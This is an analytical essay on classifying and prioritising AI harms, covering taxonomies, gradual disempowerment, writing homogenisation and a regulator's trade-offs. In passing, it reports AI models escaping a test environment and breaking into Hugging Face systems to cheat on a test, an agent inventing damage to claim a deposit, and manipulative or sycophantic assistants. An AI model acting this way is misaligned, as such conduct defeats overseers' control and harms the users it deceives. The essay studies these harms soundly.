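Small harms might also build up to a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The decisive hypothesis is that this would happen through an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. The accumulative hypothesis is that less severe disruptions would reinforce one another and gradually weaken society past a threshold, until some trigger caused a collapse from which it couldn't recover.

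Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and rights violations have already weakened society when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The trigger in this story is enormous, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the earlier build-up. A better test would be to model the same blackout in a society without those weaknesses. Kasirzadeh also responds to the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of disruption from Covid-19 showed. But the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that they become irreversible.

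The distinction is still useful for deciding who should monitor which risks. Decisive risks call for central oversight of the most advanced systems. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find. Such a network could detect diffuse harms far less severe than a collapse, although Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical thresholds lie.

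### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future as AI takes over more of the work that people do, even without a triggering event or an AI system that sets out to seize power. Several of the best objections come from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the Alignment Forum. Others come from Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a sociological critique of both this argument and Kasirzadeh's.

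| Premise | Strongest objection |
|---|---|
| 1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but not automatically | They have always served some people much better than others |
| 2. People keep them that way by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought | Needing people's work is weak protection, since slave economies needed it too |
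| 3. If AI replaces that work, people lose both kinds of influence | People would still own capital and could tax what AI earns |
| 4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those results more effectively | People may see who is doing badly and copy those who are flourishing |
| 5. Trouble in one system makes the others worse | Systems also restrain each other, and people organise and resist |
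| 6. Humanity ends up unable to command resources or influence what happens | The change is gradual, so people can respond, and those in power have strong reasons not to lose it |

Much depends on the third premise. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of the American economy, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI does the work, most people lose their main income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that the money would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and that governments could redistribute it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that redistribution moves the problem to the state. A government funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens, much as governments funded by oil revenue do, while people who live on its payments become more dependent on it.

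This answer gives good reason to expect that most people, but not all, will lose influence. The critical notes ask how the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would lose control if their AI systems were reliable and told them what was coming. They conclude that extreme concentration of power is much more likely than the disempowerment of all humans, unless AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people don't want. This is a strong objection to the sixth premise, but everyone outside that small group would have much the same complaint whether machines or a few hundred people made every important decision.

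Gradual change may also be hard to notice. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people may never experience a change in their culture as a loss, because culture shapes the preferences they use to judge it. The same difficulty arose with Bob, who endorsed his own conversion to conspiracy theories. But the people in a society rarely all change at the same speed, and those who had used AI less could still object.

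Jedlička expects such objections to matter. He criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only feedback that makes the danger worse and leaving out conflict and organised resistance. This is a little unfair, since Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit et al. explain that resistance might fail because competitors would replace anyone who held back. But Kulveit et al. don't show that this competitive pressure would be stronger than the resistance.

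### Do shared models make people write and think alike?

Researchers can already look for a narrowing of what people write, which is one kind of cultural change. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more alike. Anderson and colleagues found a similar pattern in brainstorming, where people felt more productive but their ideas converged. As with the wordy notices, each person has a reason to use the tool even if the group is worse off.

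In the largest study, Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). This could hide clues to a writer's personality or mental health. That would be a loss for researchers, but some writers may be glad if employers can no longer guess their background from their prose.

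A narrowing of opinion would be more serious. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review earlier work in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* and warn that models may standardise reasoning as well as language. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which models made writing more uniform and influenced the views people expressed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that people will hear fewer ways of describing a problem, and that private conversations with AI give critics no shared text to dispute, though they don't expect everyone to adopt one ideology.

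Some of the evidence that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests is weaker than it looks. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a paper that made this claim by comparing answers to the same request with answers to unrelated ones. But two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that much of the similarity came from answering the same request, though some remained after accounting for this. They also found that better prompts reliably made the answers more varied.

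Two further problems limit what we can conclude. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports that a common measure of similarity between texts is sensitive to their length, so a change in length could be mistaken for a change in variety. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that most studies compare text written by AI alone with text written by people alone, although most users combine the two.

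*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models what happens when writers adapt to AI and AI learns from what they write. Sharing one AI model can greatly reduce variety, while personalised models and writers' own preferences can preserve it. But an assistant that adapts to each user may also harden the beliefs that user already has, which could make disagreements more stubborn even if prose becomes more uniform.

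To test whether AI narrows the range of opinion, researchers could ask several thousand people to write about a local problem, such as high rents. They would randomly assign each person to write without AI, with a single model used by the whole group, or with one of several models. Readers who didn't know which group a text came from would then count the distinct causes and solutions in equal-sized samples from each group. If people sharing one model proposed fewer than people using several, the narrowing would come from sharing a model, not just from using AI.

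### Overloaded institutions

Public bodies rely on the effort it takes to write a complaint or an appeal to keep the number they receive manageable. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how activists flooded local offices with requests for public records after the 2020 American election. Maricopa County, in Arizona, had to move substantial staff time from running elections to finding documents. This happened before modern chatbots existed, so the case shows how vulnerable such offices are but isn't evidence of harm from AI. One person using AI can produce thousands of different, plausible requests with almost no effort.

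Checking whether a message is genuine also takes much more work than faking one. In January 2024, calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire, and tracing them took an investigation across several states. Even honest submissions can mislead officials who treat a large number of polished letters as a sign that people care strongly, since such a letter may now take ten seconds to write.

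An office could use AI to sort what it receives, but bias in the system would then affect whose letters a human reads. Fees and more complicated forms would reduce the number of submissions mainly by deterring people with little money or time. For public consultations, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues prefer votes by citizens on short statements or randomly selected panels, both of which are harder to flood. These methods could work for a decision about a new road, but not for a tribunal where every tenant has a right to a hearing.

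A longer queue at the tribunal doesn't always mean something has gone wrong, since some tenants may always have had good claims but been unable to manage the forms. The tribunal could compare the success rates of AI-assisted appeals and other appeals. If the rates are similar, the old system was keeping out good claims, and the tribunal needs more staff. If most of the new appeals fail, limits on automated filing are easier to justify. If most of them succeed because one lettings platform keeps approving claims for stains that don't exist, the regulator should make the platform stop and bill it for the hearings.

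## How existing schemes classify AI harms

Anyone who wants to count AI harms, or tell whether they are increasing, first has to decide what kinds there are. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects documents that propose such categories. By March 2026 it included 74 documents, which together list 1,725 risks. People often use one word for different problems. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a government using AI to watch its citizens.

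A taxonomy is a scheme that sorts harms or risks into named categories by a stated rule. A single taxonomy would remove this confusion if everyone adopted it, but that is unlikely because people need categories for different purposes. An investigator wants to know what caused a harm, a court wants to know what the victim lost, and a campaigner may want to know which groups are harmed repeatedly.

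### By area of life

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021) was one of the first taxonomies for language models. It sorts risks into six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of sensitive information, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, and effects on jobs and the environment. Slattery and colleagues adapted these areas, added a seventh for the safety and failures of AI systems themselves, and divided the seven into 24 subdomains.

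| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses and attacks |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
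| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of agency and autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive races; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing goals that conflict with ours; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; risks from many AI systems interacting |

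The average framework in the collection covers eight of the 24, and the most complete covers 20. The list is therefore a good check for omissions. Researchers have also used it when asking experts to rank AI risks.

### By cause

Slattery and colleagues also sort the same risks by three facts about their cause:

- entity: whether a human or an AI system caused the risk
- intent: whether it was an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal
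- timing: whether it arises before or after deployment.

Each has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. The frameworks attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. They place 62% of risks after deployment.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI going wrong, uses the same fields for real events. An automatic classifier labelled AI as the main cause of 699 of 988 incidents, or 71%. That is much higher than the frameworks' 42%, but the classifier worked from news stories, which tend to present AI as the main actor.

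Knowing the cause helps in choosing a remedy, since training staff won't fix a faulty model. But the entity field works badly for shared causes. The landlord told his AI agent to recover as much of the deposit as it could, and the agent invented a stain, so both contributed to the harm. A coder must pick one of them or choose "other", which also includes cases where the cause is unknown.

Bengio and colleagues use a simpler scheme that sorts harms by origin. Malicious use includes scams and cyberattacks, malfunctions include unreliable output and loss of control, and systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy. The phone company's assistant that makes customers feel guilty about leaving is hard to place. The company isn't malicious in the usual sense, the assistant does what its training rewarded, and one customer's wasted year of payments isn't systemic.

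### By damaged interest

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), first classifies harms by what the victim suffered. Tangible harms are observable and verifiable: injury, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. Intangible harms include harmful content, unequal treatment, and violations of privacy, rights or democratic norms. The framework also separates harm that happened from harm that could reasonably have happened.

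Damage counts as an AI harm only if it is directly linked to the system's behaviour, meaning that it would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018 meets this test, because the car's model was slow to recognise her. A driverless train's crash into a wall in Delhi in 2017 does not, because staff had left the brakes off after maintenance.

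This is the counterfactual comparison again, and it has the same difficulty with backup causes. If a swindler who used a cloned voice had a skilled human mimic standing by, the victim would have lost the money anyway, so the theft would not count as an AI harm.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories, ten of them based on CSET's. A language model rates every event in the AI Incident Database in each category, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic.

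*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar scheme, designed for the general public as well as experts. It draws on more than 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC repository. Its nine types of harm are autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. These divide into 69 specific harms, and coders mark each one as actual or potential.

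### By social relation

Two people can lose the same thing and have different complaints. If a bank's system refuses one man a loan because of a typing error and another because of his race, both go without the money, but only the second has suffered discrimination. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and arrived at five types of harm that bring out such differences:

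- Representational harms reinforce demeaning beliefs about a group, as when a search for "unprofessional hairstyles" mostly returns pictures of Black women.
- Allocative harms deprive disadvantaged groups of money or opportunities.
- Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some groups. One study of speech recognition found a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.
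- Interpersonal harms damage relations between people or someone's sense of control, as when a man stalks his former partner through her car's app.
- Societal harms affect institutions, culture or the environment.

The scheme is most useful when a group's position explains the harm, and less useful for flattery or emotional dependence, which can affect anyone. Both would probably count as interpersonal harms, along with stalking, although their remedies have little in common.

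### By moral theory

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) lists 66 harms in eleven categories, a scheme called HARM66+. To show that the categories aren't arbitrary, Khan and Prithula compare each one with eleven moral theories, including utilitarianism, deontology (ethics based on duties) and environmental ethics. They mark each theory as condemning the category directly, indirectly or conditionally, or as neutral. For example, utilitarianism condemns psychological harm directly because such harm reduces wellbeing, while natural law theory condemns it only indirectly because the theory focuses on the body.

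Khan and Prithula then turn the marks into numbers and run a significance test on each category. They find that all eleven pass, and report strong consensus on nine and moderate consensus on two.

These tests add nothing to the argument, because every category was bound to pass. They check only whether each category's average differs from zero, and no theory was marked neutral on anything. The published averages match a scale of 3 for direct, 2 for indirect and 1 for conditional. Even the least favourable mixture of eleven marks on that scale, three 3s and eight 1s, gives a p-value below 0.001, well under the usual threshold of 0.05.

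A significance test also assumes something like a random sample, but Khan and Prithula chose their theories deliberately. Their consensus ratings can also depend on a single mark. Social or relational harm averages exactly 2.00, the cut-off for "strong", so changing one theory's mark from direct to indirect would lower the rating to "moderate".

A more basic problem is that things called "fraud" or "oppression" are hard to defend under almost any moral theory. A better test would include doubtful cases, such as the comforting lie about the dog or the companion app's failed plea, and have several philosophers rate them independently. Their disagreements would show which complaints depend on a particular theory. The existing marks show a little of this dependence: damage to relationships is only conditionally wrong under utilitarianism but directly wrong under deontology.

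Khan and Prithula are right that reversibility and duration affect how bad a harm is, but some notes in their table of durations seem to be next to the wrong harms. The note beside psychological harm is about economic damage, and the note on trauma is beside digital harm.

### One phone call, coded seven ways

A father gets a call in his daughter's voice. She is crying, says she caused a car crash, and asks for money for a lawyer. He transfers $20,000, most of his savings. The caller cloned the daughter's voice from videos she had posted online, and she was at work the whole time.

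| Scheme | Likely code | What a reader learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | Human, intentional, after deployment | Somebody planned it | Who was hurt, and any carelessness by the company that sold the cloning tool |
| Slattery and colleagues, by domain | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | It belongs to a common kind of misuse, with 193 recorded incidents | The daughter |
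| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use: AI-generated content and criminal activity | The danger came from the user's purpose, not a malfunction | What anybody lost |
| MIT AI Risk Repository tracker | Financial loss, psychological harm and perhaps epistemic harm, each with a severity | How badly the call hurt people | Who did it and why |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Financial and psychological harm to the father; loss of autonomy for the daughter | She lost control over her own identity | How the call came about |
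| Shelby and colleagues | Interpersonal: reduced wellbeing and violation of privacy | The caller exploited a family relationship and took her voice without consent | The savings, which fit "economic loss" only loosely because that category is mainly about inequality |
| Khan and Prithula | Financial exploitation, loss of money, identity theft, exploitation of vulnerability | Specific labels for both victims | The cause, and whether two of the labels describe the same loss |

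The harm to the daughter is easy to overlook. She lost no money, but the caller used her voice to rob her father, and he may now hesitate when she really needs help. Only schemes that allow several harms per event can record hers alongside her father's, and the coder still has to think of including it.

The codes for cause and damaged interest are the most useful pair. In a voice-cloning scam, the police need to know that a person planned the call, while the bank and the family need to know what each victim lost. A good incident record would keep cause and damaged interest in separate fields, with a line for each victim. It would also allow for more than one responsible party, since "human, intentional" describes the caller but not a company that lets anybody clone a voice without checking for consent.

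If the father had hung up and phoned his daughter, he would have lost nothing. A coder using CSET's framework could still record the call as potential harm, which is useful for prevention. But the father would also have a complaint about the attempt itself, and none of the seven schemes has a clear category for a wrong that leaves nobody worse off. Hoffmann and Frase require an entity that experiences harm or potential harm, and Abercrombie and colleagues define harm as damage. The colleague who never learns about the sexual deepfake would appear in their records only if the coder treated a violated right as damage.

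### Overlapping categories

Some overlap between categories is harmless. The father lost money and suffered distress, so it is correct to give the call two labels. Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately allow this overlap. They separate a person's failing health from damage to public health because the victims differ.

When two labels fit the same harm equally well, coders have to guess and the totals become unreliable. The case of the woman whose assistant told her not to apologise to her friend could fit at least three of the Repository's subdomains. Their descriptions include weakened social ties (under overreliance), handing decisions to AI (under lost autonomy) and failures in areas that need moral reasoning (under poor robustness). Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their domains are not mutually exclusive.

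Political oppression appears under both harms to society and harms to individuals in Khan and Prithula's scheme, although they claim that its categories are mutually exclusive. They checked each category by asking whether removing it would leave some harms impossible to express. This test can show that a category is needed, but it doesn't detect overlap between categories.

### Causes listed as harms

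The Repository's domains include both harms, such as environmental damage, and conditions that lead to harms, such as competitive races between developers, weak regulation and lack of transparency. The largest subdomain in the AI Incident Database is "lack of capability or robustness", with 253 incidents. A regulator can learn from that count that systems often fail, but the count doesn't separate fatal crashes from wrong answers about opening hours.

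Mixing faults with their results makes sense in a list for developers, who need to look for faults before anybody is hurt. But such a list is a poor basis for adding up harms, because it can count one event twice, as a fault and as its result.

Separating causes from harms also lets researchers study the link between them. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026) argue in *ECHO* that existing harm taxonomies have little connection with research on the biases that produce harm. They wrote short scenarios about biased systems in hiring and medical diagnosis, then asked people and a language model which of Shelby's five types of harm would follow. The answers differed by setting, so a list that ties each cause to the same harm in every setting would often be wrong. However, these were judgements about imagined cases, not observed harms.

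### Why the MIT tracker added psychological and epistemic harm

Hoffmann and Frase recognised psychological harm but did not track it in their own version of the framework for the AI Incident Database. They tracked only three kinds of intangible harm: harmful content, unequal treatment, and violations of rights or democratic norms. These came up often, interested policymakers, and were relatively easy to confirm from published reports.

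The MIT tracker added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse to the older list. Its description gives no reasons, but the older list would miss some cases. For example, a man whose delusions deepened over months of talking to a chatbot might be included only if he injured himself or lost money. Epistemic harm concerns what people know and believe. "Harmful content" describes a text or image, not its effect on anybody's beliefs, so it covers a forged video but not the care worker's genuine one, which the family doubted because of other people's forgeries.

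The additions bring back the difficulty that CSET had avoided. A reporter covering a chatbot's bad medical advice may not ask how the patient felt afterwards. The tracker would then rate the psychological harm as negligible, because its lowest level includes cases where nobody reported any. Separate codes for "none" and "not reported" would be an easy improvement.

### Why it cannot record diffuse harms

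The MIT AI Risk Repository warns that its tracker misses harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. In the case of the overloaded housing tribunal, each tenant's appeal is honest, so nobody reports it as an incident. If somebody did, it would rate as negligible in all 13 categories. Adding a category wouldn't help, because the delay isn't a feature of any single appeal. Recording the delay would take different data, such as the tribunal's average waiting time each month.

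A scheme for sorting risks can include harms that don't come from a single incident more easily than a scheme for sorting incidents can. Shelby and colleagues state that societal harms need not come from a single incident. But having a category for a harm doesn't show that the harm has happened, so researchers would still have to measure it.

This limitation affects how to read the incident counts. The five most common domains account for 948 of the 988 classified incidents. If each incident is assigned to only one domain, the remaining 40 cover overreliance, loss of autonomy, and every social, economic and environmental harm. A regulator who set priorities by these counts would largely ignore emotional dependence and lost autonomy, which tend to develop gradually and in private.

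### Do coders agree?

Categories are little use for counting harms if two careful people classify the same event differently. Hoffmann and Frase found that annotators agreed most often about deaths and less often about intangible harms. In one incident, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. Some people might say this disappointed the fans, and others that it caused the referee real distress.

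*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the Repository's risks into its seven domains. The model matched the existing human labels 83% of the time, and many of the mismatches were defensible because the risks fitted two domains. The test compared a model with one set of labels, so it doesn't show how often people labelling the risks independently would agree, which Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested.

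The MIT AI Risk Repository says that its tracker agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is reassuring only if the experts agree well, and a high rate of agreement can be misleading for rare harms. If two coders each mark a random 5% of incidents as psychologically harmful, they will still agree on about 90% of incidents, because they both leave most of them unmarked.

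Abercrombie and colleagues measure agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Over nine rounds, members of their working group made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents and rewrote definitions that caused disagreement. But the annotators belonged to the group that wrote the taxonomy, so they may have agreed partly because they had already discussed what the words meant. In a stronger test, outsiders would annotate new incidents, and the results would include a chance-corrected score for each category. If annotators agreed much less about psychological harm than about financial loss, changes in the yearly count of psychological harms would be less reliable.

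### Who can be a victim?

Khan and Prithula list the broadest range of victims, including the dead, animals, ecosystems, institutions and artificial life forms. A list this long needs some defence, because something can be damaged without being wronged. If a bridge is damaged, for example, only the people who own or use it have grounds for complaint.

The dead are harder to classify. This list includes, as a deceased individual, the father whose daughter had an app imitate him after he had refused. CSET's framework probably excludes him because he can no longer experience anything. A coder could still record harm to a living relative, but the app comforted the daughter, so the case might not be recorded at all. A separate field for violated wishes would let coders record it without deciding whether the dead can be harmed.

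Khan and Prithula mention harm between generations but leave future people off their list. If data centres drain an aquifer, people born decades later may go short of water. They can be harmed even though they don't exist yet, just as someone who buries a bomb that kills a child in 20 years has clearly harmed the child. Parfit's non-identity problem is harder to answer. If AI changes whom people meet and when they have children, many of those born later would never have existed otherwise. On the comparative account, such a person isn't harmed by that change unless her life is worse than no life at all. Measuring her situation against a level of wellbeing that anyone could expect avoids this result, which is a reason to prefer that baseline for long-term harms.

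The most disputed possible victims of AI harms are AI systems themselves. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if some AI systems merit moral consideration, making them safe could easily wrong them. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain built in 2080. Her developers trick her into thinking she has escaped, erase her memory when she makes undesirable choices, and make her afraid until she stops thinking unwanted thoughts. Doing this to a human would be a grave wrong. Bradley and Saad think similar problems could arise with advanced successors to today's language models.

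Supporters of including AI systems can add that people have ignored animal suffering when that was profitable, and that nobody will collect evidence about a harm that has no category. Only 3% of the frameworks in the Repository mention AI welfare. Slattery and colleagues think it deserves attention until we can confidently rule out sentience in increasingly advanced systems.

Opponents can reply that there is no accepted way to detect harm to an AI system. Language models learn from human writing, so they can produce moving descriptions of pain whether or not they feel any. In the chat logs of people with delusions, chatbots often claimed to be sentient, and treating such claims as reports of harm could make those delusions worse. A company ordered to delete a model might also cite the model's interests to resist the order. And if developers can run a million copies of a model, giving each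 copy even a little moral weight could make harms to the copies outweigh harms to people.

Bradley and Saad's case is stronger for Emma than for a chatbot. Emma works like a human brain, which is good reason to think she has experiences, while a chatbot may resemble us mainly in what it writes. For now, it makes sense to record possible wrongs to AI systems separately and leave them out of totals for harm to people, which would preserve the evidence without assuming an answer to whether AI systems can be wronged.

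### Is naming a harm a political choice?

*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that taxonomies are never neutral, because institutions build them for their own purposes and decide what to name and measure. Domino and Weedon especially object to treating risk as a property of the model, because this makes technical fixes look like the obvious answer and leaves rights and accountability for later.

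In one of their examples, from 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get data that would help them cheat on the test. Some news reports described the AI as rogue or out of control, but an independent investigation described several human design decisions that had contributed. A coder could defend choosing either "AI" as the cause, which would direct attention to the models' behaviour, or "human", which would direct it to the people who set up the test.

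Shelby and colleagues accept much of this criticism of their work. They relied mainly on academic publications in English, which favour Western perspectives, and they warn that a list of known harms can stop people from imagining others.

Refusing to classify harms does not avoid the choice of which ones count. A regulator without written categories still decides which complaints to pursue, and outsiders are less likely to find out how. When definitions are published, critics can object to specific choices, such as CSET's early omission of psychological harm.

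Shared categories can also show which risks people overlook. Rao and colleagues used a common set of categories to compare risks that developers described in their models' documentation, risks in the Repository, and events in the AI Incident Database. Developers wrote mostly about technical faults and bias, while researchers wrote more about effects on society. Both groups paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common in the incident reports.

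But the comparison can show that a harm is neglected only if the harm already has a name. To find unnamed harms, a taxonomy's maintainers could let people describe what happened in their own words before choosing a category, publish the cases filed under "other", and ask the people affected what the new categories should be.

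## Deciding which harms come first

A regulator with the staff to investigate one AI product this year has to choose between two harms:

- Harm A: a phone company's assistant uses guilt trips to keep customers. With probability 0.9, a million people will each pay for a month of service they don't want, at a cost of 1 unit of wellbeing each.
- Harm B: a companion app agrees with whatever its users believe, including delusions. With probability 0.5, a thousand vulnerable people will each develop a lasting illness, at a cost of 500 units each.

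### What the main ranking rules recommend

The usual rule is to multiply probability by severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 recommends it. By this rule A comes first, because its expected total is 900,000 units (1,000,000 × 1 × 0.9) and B's is 250,000 (1,000 × 500 × 0.5).

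This result depends heavily on the figure of 500. If the illness were counted as more than 1,800 units per person, B would lead under the same rule. Before doing the arithmetic, somebody has to make a subjective judgement about how many unwanted phone bills are as bad as a lasting illness.

The rule also ignores that the phone company can refund its customers later, while nobody can give the ill users their health back. If the regulator multiplies irreversible losses by four, B rises to 1,000,000 and overtakes A, as it would with any multiplier above 3.6. Raising B's figure is fair if the 500 units cover only the first year of illness, but if they cover each person's whole life, the multiplier counts the length of the illness twice.

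A third approach gives priority to the worst off. In its strictest form, only the largest loss to any one person matters, so B comes first because 500 is more than 1. Few people would accept the strict form in every case, since it would require saving one person from losing 500 units before saving a billion people from losing 499. A milder form gives extra weight to each unit that a badly off person loses, which puts B first if the weight is above 3.6. Philosophers usually give this priority to people whose lives are going badly overall, not to those who lose most from one event. If the phone customers were destitute and the app's users otherwise fortunate, the case for B would be weaker.

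The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) offer a test for companies that can't address every harm at once. According to Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 24*, they should start with the impacts on human rights that are most severe, or that delay would make impossible to remedy. The official commentary in Shift's *PILLAR 2* defines severity by "scale, scope and irremediable character", where scale is how grave the harm is and scope is how many people it affects. B is graver and harder to remedy, but A affects more people. The test has no formula for combining the three criteria, but it favours B because it gives priority to harms that delay would make impossible to remedy. Severity doesn't depend on probability under this test, so a company can't give a grave harm lower priority just by calling it unlikely.

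Some philosophers put rights before welfare, so no total of small benefits can justify violating a person's rights. This could put A first, because the phone company manipulates every customer it pressures, while the maker of the companion app may have taken reasonable care and violated nobody's rights. But if the maker knew that the app fed delusions and kept selling it, B involves a graver violation than A. The rule is most useful for excluding trade-offs such as letting a company manipulate some customers because others save money. It works less well as a ranking, because it can place a trivial violation above a terrible misfortune.

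El-Sayed and colleagues rank the mechanisms of AI persuasion rather than the harms that follow. They rank each mechanism by how likely it is to cause process harm (damage to a person's reasoning), which developers can judge without knowing where people will use a model. Deception and manipulative strategies rank highest because they undermine reasoning whatever the subject. Human-like behaviour, building trust and rapport, and changing how choices appear rank in the middle. Personalisation ranks lowest because fitting an honest argument to someone's interests does little damage to their reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues call the ordering inexact, invite others to contest it, and intend it only for deciding which safeguards to develop first.

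This ranking puts A before B. Guilt trips are a manipulative strategy, while El-Sayed and colleagues discuss both sycophancy and adapting to a user's views under personalisation. That placement looks wrong because later experiments found that flattery made people more certain they were in the right, while tailoring political arguments made them barely more persuasive. Sycophancy should rank separately from personalisation and well above it.

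| Rule | What decides the case | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Probability times severity | 900,000 against 250,000 | A |
| The same, with irreversible loss multiplied by four | 900,000 against 1,000,000 | B |
| Priority to the worst off | A loss of 1 each against 500 each | B |
| UN human-rights test | B is graver and harder to remedy, A is wider | Probably B |
| Rights before welfare | Whether the app's maker knew about the danger | A if it did not, B if it did |
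| Ranking by mechanism | Manipulation against personalisation | A |

B is the better choice for this regulator. If it waits a year to deal with the phone company, it can still order refunds, but a year's delay on B could leave hundreds of people permanently ill. This reason would no longer apply if the company were about to go bankrupt, because the customers' losses would then be irreversible too.

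### The largest harm is not always the best place to start

Where to spend money depends on how much of each harm the spending would prevent, as well as on the harm's size. Suppose investigating harm A would prevent 10% of it, because the company would find other ways to pressure customers, while investigating harm B would prevent half of it, because the app's maker could fix the problem with one change. Investigating A would prevent an expected 90,000 units of harm, and investigating B 125,000. B would then come first even under the rule that ranked A higher, without any extra weight for irreversible loss.

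The regulator should therefore compare what each possible action would achieve. This often takes more evidence than comparing harms, because it requires knowing how well a remedy works. A small harm with a cheap, proven remedy can deserve attention before a large one that nobody knows how to reduce. The large one may still deserve research into possible remedies.

### How 272 experts ranked AI risks

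Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see other people's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025, with 214 experts completing all three. The study covered the 24 risks in the AI Risk Repository, and each expert rated severity only for risks they said they knew about.

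For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

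| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

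Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%, but only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

The order of the top five means little, because only 0.05 of a point separates the first from the fifth. The percentages can't be added together, because an AI-designed biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon, and one disaster could cause another. The team did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was.

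The difference between the scenarios is also hard to interpret. Pragmatic mitigations lowered the average severity rating by about 0.4 points, but the team described them in a single sentence to avoid steering the answers. Some experts may have imagined strict laws and others a few voluntary promises. The largest reductions were mostly in risks that started with high ratings, which could mean that these risks are easier to reduce or that their ratings had more room to drop.

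### Who is exposed and who is responsible

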